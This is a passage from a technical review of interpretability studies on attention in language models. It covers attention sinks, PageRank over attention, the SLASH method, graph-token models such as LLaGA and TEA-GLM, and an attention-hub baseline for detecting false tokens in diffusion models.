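The relevant labels ranked lower when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, even with the neighbors at the same average distance. Their ranks also fell with distance, and fell faster for wrong answers. This suggests that attention from the last token tracks the evidence the model uses.

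The number of neighbors could explain part of the difference, though. If rank is the number of tokens with more attention, the best possible average rank is 9.5 for twenty one-token labels and 0.5 for two. Counting twenty labels is presumably also harder than counting two. Loveland and colleagues matched right and wrong answers on distance but not on the number of neighbors. The labels are also critical mainly as a group. If seven of ten neighbors have the label "Theory", changing any one of those labels doesn't change the answer.

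Their explanation for the effect of distance is RoPE, the rotary position encoding. If a query and a key match equally well at all of the encoding's rotation speeds, the share of the match that survives at a distance of x tokens is about

r = 1 − (ln x + 0.577) / ln b

where b is a constant of the encoding, often 10,000. At 50 tokens, 51% of the match survives, and at 500 tokens 26%. With b at 1,000,000, 51% survives at 500 tokens. Loveland and colleagues confirmed the decay in simulations with artificial queries and keys, where attention strength fell by up to half. Trained heads can evidently avoid much of this loss, since retrieval heads attend to facts thousands of tokens away.

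They also intervened on attention directly by adding a bonus, in the first half of the layers, to the match between tokens of different nodes. The bonus was larger the closer the nodes were in the network. On the Cora citation network, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.4% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 69.3% to 87.9% in Ministral-3B. More attention to the right tokens may well have caused the improvement, but the bonus is calculated from the network itself, so it also gives the model information about which nodes are neighbors, which is part of what the model was supposed to work out from the text.

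*Attention Basin* (2025) reports a different effect of position. When a prompt lists several documents or examples, models give more attention to the first and last items than to those in between, and they do better when the most relevant items are in the positions that get the most attention. If position affects attention and attention affects the answer, an attention ranking can correctly identify the item the model used even when another item contains the correct answer.

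### Structure that the sink dilutes

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SLASH the Sink*, examined attention among the tokens of the prompt itself, which is closer to what PageRank uses. They gave models a graph as a list of edges grouped by starting node, such as (0,1) (0,3) (2,3). They compared each head's attention with a table that marks which tokens belong to edges from the same node. In some middle-layer heads of Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, attention closely matched this structure, apart from a large share that went to the first token.

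Position may account for some of the match. Edges from the same node are next to each other, so a head that simply favors nearby tokens will match the table fairly well. The method for selecting heads penalizes attention to another node's edges, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Liu and colleagues argue that the sink dilutes the structural information. If every token gives the sink a share λ of its attention, the difference between the outputs of two tokens shrinks to 1 − λ times what it would be without the sink. With λ = 0.8, a fifth of the difference remains. Their method, SLASH, lowers the sink's weight and distributes the freed attention among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Lowering the sink's share from 0.8 to 0.4 triples the other tokens' weights.

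This change doesn't affect how each query ranks the ordinary tokens (those other than the sink), but it can change their PageRank. With a damping factor of 0.85 and a sink that takes 80% of the attention, a walk that starts at an ordinary token visits an average of 1/(1 − 0.85 × 0.2) = 1.2 ordinary tokens before it jumps or reaches the sink. If the sink takes 40%, the average is 2.0. PageRank therefore hardly follows chains of attention between ordinary tokens when the sink is strong.

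SLASH raised average accuracy on nine graph tasks in all five general-purpose models tested, for example from 28.2% to 35.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 17.4% to 36.7% in Qwen3-8B. Two details make it doubtful that the structural pattern caused these gains.

The gains depended on changing more than the heads that showed the pattern. When Liu and colleagues applied SLASH only to those heads, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at detecting cycles fell from 39.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy rose to 90.5% when they applied it to every head in the same layers, and to 81.0% when they applied it to every layer. Weakening the sink in general seems to have helped this model more than strengthening the heads with the right structure.

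Some of the improvement with SLASH probably also comes from the model giving more answers in a usable form. On a yes-or-no question about whether a molecule inhibits HIV, Qwen3-8B scored 0.3% without SLASH and 67.0% with it. Several other models scored exactly 93.2% and one scored 6.8%, the scores a model would get by always giving the same answer. Since 0.3% is far below both, Qwen3-8B must usually have given neither a clear yes nor a clear no. On three of the graph tasks, including finding the shortest path, it scored zero both with and without SLASH.

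### Models with graph tokens

Some models receive a graph as a series of graph tokens instead of text. These tokens are vectors computed from the graph's structure and its nodes' texts, and they take the place of word vectors in the prompt. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* found that one such model, LLaGA, gave less attention to the words that reversed the task than to any other group of tokens. The study measured attention from the output, averaged over heads and over three groups of layers.

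LLaGA's low attention to "least probable" accurately reflected how little those words affected its answers on Cora. When told to give the least probable category of a paper instead of the right one, LLaGA repeated its original correct answer about 98% of the time. When *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* replaced the instruction with a sentence about ducks planning a concert, LLaGA still named a category in 99% of cases.

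LLaGA gave most of its attention to the rest of the instruction, which it also seems to have used very little. This is evidence against using attention to identify the tokens that matter. However, some of that attention may have gone to the list of categories, which stayed in the prompt in the duck test.

GraphGPT, another of these models, gave the reversing words more attention and repeated its original answer only about 25% of the time. The comparison is less clear than it looks because GraphGPT was tested on a version of Cora with 70 categories, and the reversal score covers only the 19% of original questions the model had answered correctly. The score also counts almost any output other than the original answer as a success, even a meaningless one.

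Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Graph Tokens Sink*, tested whether graph sinks, which are graph tokens with massive activations, matter for a task. They did not use attention or PageRank to define these sinks. For each test item, they removed the two strongest sinks, removed two other graph tokens at random, or swapped the positions of two sinks with those of two other tokens. The task was to sort papers into categories. They tested LLaGA, which uses 111 graph tokens for this task, and TEA-GLM, which uses five. The table gives accuracy on 500 test items per dataset for LLaGA and 300 for TEA-GLM.

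| Model and dataset | No change | Two strongest sinks removed | Two other tokens removed | Sinks swapped with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Arxiv | 77.0% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| LLaGA, Cora | 88.4% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.6% | 95.0% | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| TEA-GLM, Arxiv | 56.7% | 56.7% | 44.4% | 56.4% |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.3% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 83.3% |

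Removing other tokens often made a difference, while removing the sinks made almost none. This is unsurprising for LLaGA, because its two strongest sinks were always padding (blank tokens that fill the sequence when a node has few neighbors). The token for the paper that LLaGA had to classify was never a sink. The contrast was weaker when the models had to predict whether two nodes were linked. On PubMed, for instance, TEA-GLM did slightly worse without its sinks (60.7%) than without two other tokens (61.4%).

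These results are evidence against activation size as a sign of importance, but not necessarily against attention. TEA-GLM's sinks were mostly its first two graph tokens, while the last three often received more attention. On Arxiv, removing two tokens outside the sinks lowered performance by 12 points, while removing the sinks did not lower it, so the more attended tokens were also more important there. On the other two datasets, neither removal had much effect on TEA-GLM.

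In LLaGA, attention to the padding sinks rose as the number of real neighbors fell, which fits the explanation that sinks absorb attention that a head has no better use for. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues removed all the sinks, new ones appeared in LLaGA at many other positions. Whether a token is a sink can therefore depend on which other tokens are present.

### A direct test of hubs in diffusion language models

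*TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing hubs themselves, though in a different type of language model. It covers the detection of false statements in two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which draft a whole answer at once and refine it over several passes. Every token can attend to every other, so no causal mask favors the start of the text. One of the paper's baselines tests the "Hub Hypothesis", that factually grounded tokens act as attention hubs while made-up ones receive little attention.

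The baseline links two tokens when the attention between them in the last layer, averaged over heads, exceeds a threshold. It scores each token in the answer by its number of links. Hemmat and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen pair of one true and one false token in the right order. Random scores would get 0.5. Each dataset had 300 test examples.

| Score for each token | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
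|---|---|---|
| Number of attention links | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Share of its attention that goes to the prompt | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Probability the model gave the token | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Uncertainty of the model's prediction | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Trained network on one attention graph | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| TDGNet, trained on graphs from several passes | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Hub status did not show that a token was grounded, and the model's uncertainty was a much better indicator. Even with the ranking reversed, the hub score would reach only 0.57 and 0.54.

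The claim about hubs concerns input tokens, but this test scores tokens that the model generated. Grounded tokens are also not the same as task-critical ones, and the score is a simple count of links, not PageRank. The direction of the links is unclear, because Hemmat and colleagues describe the score as attention received, but their formulas, taken literally, count the tokens that a given token attends to.

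The trained networks' much higher scores suggest that attention graphs may contain information about grounding that a simple count misses. But those networks also receive the tokens' internal vectors, which may explain part of the difference. In a related test on whole answers, removing the links lowered TDGNet's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.72 to 0.43. A trained detector should not score below chance (0.5), so that drop may exaggerate how much the links contribute.
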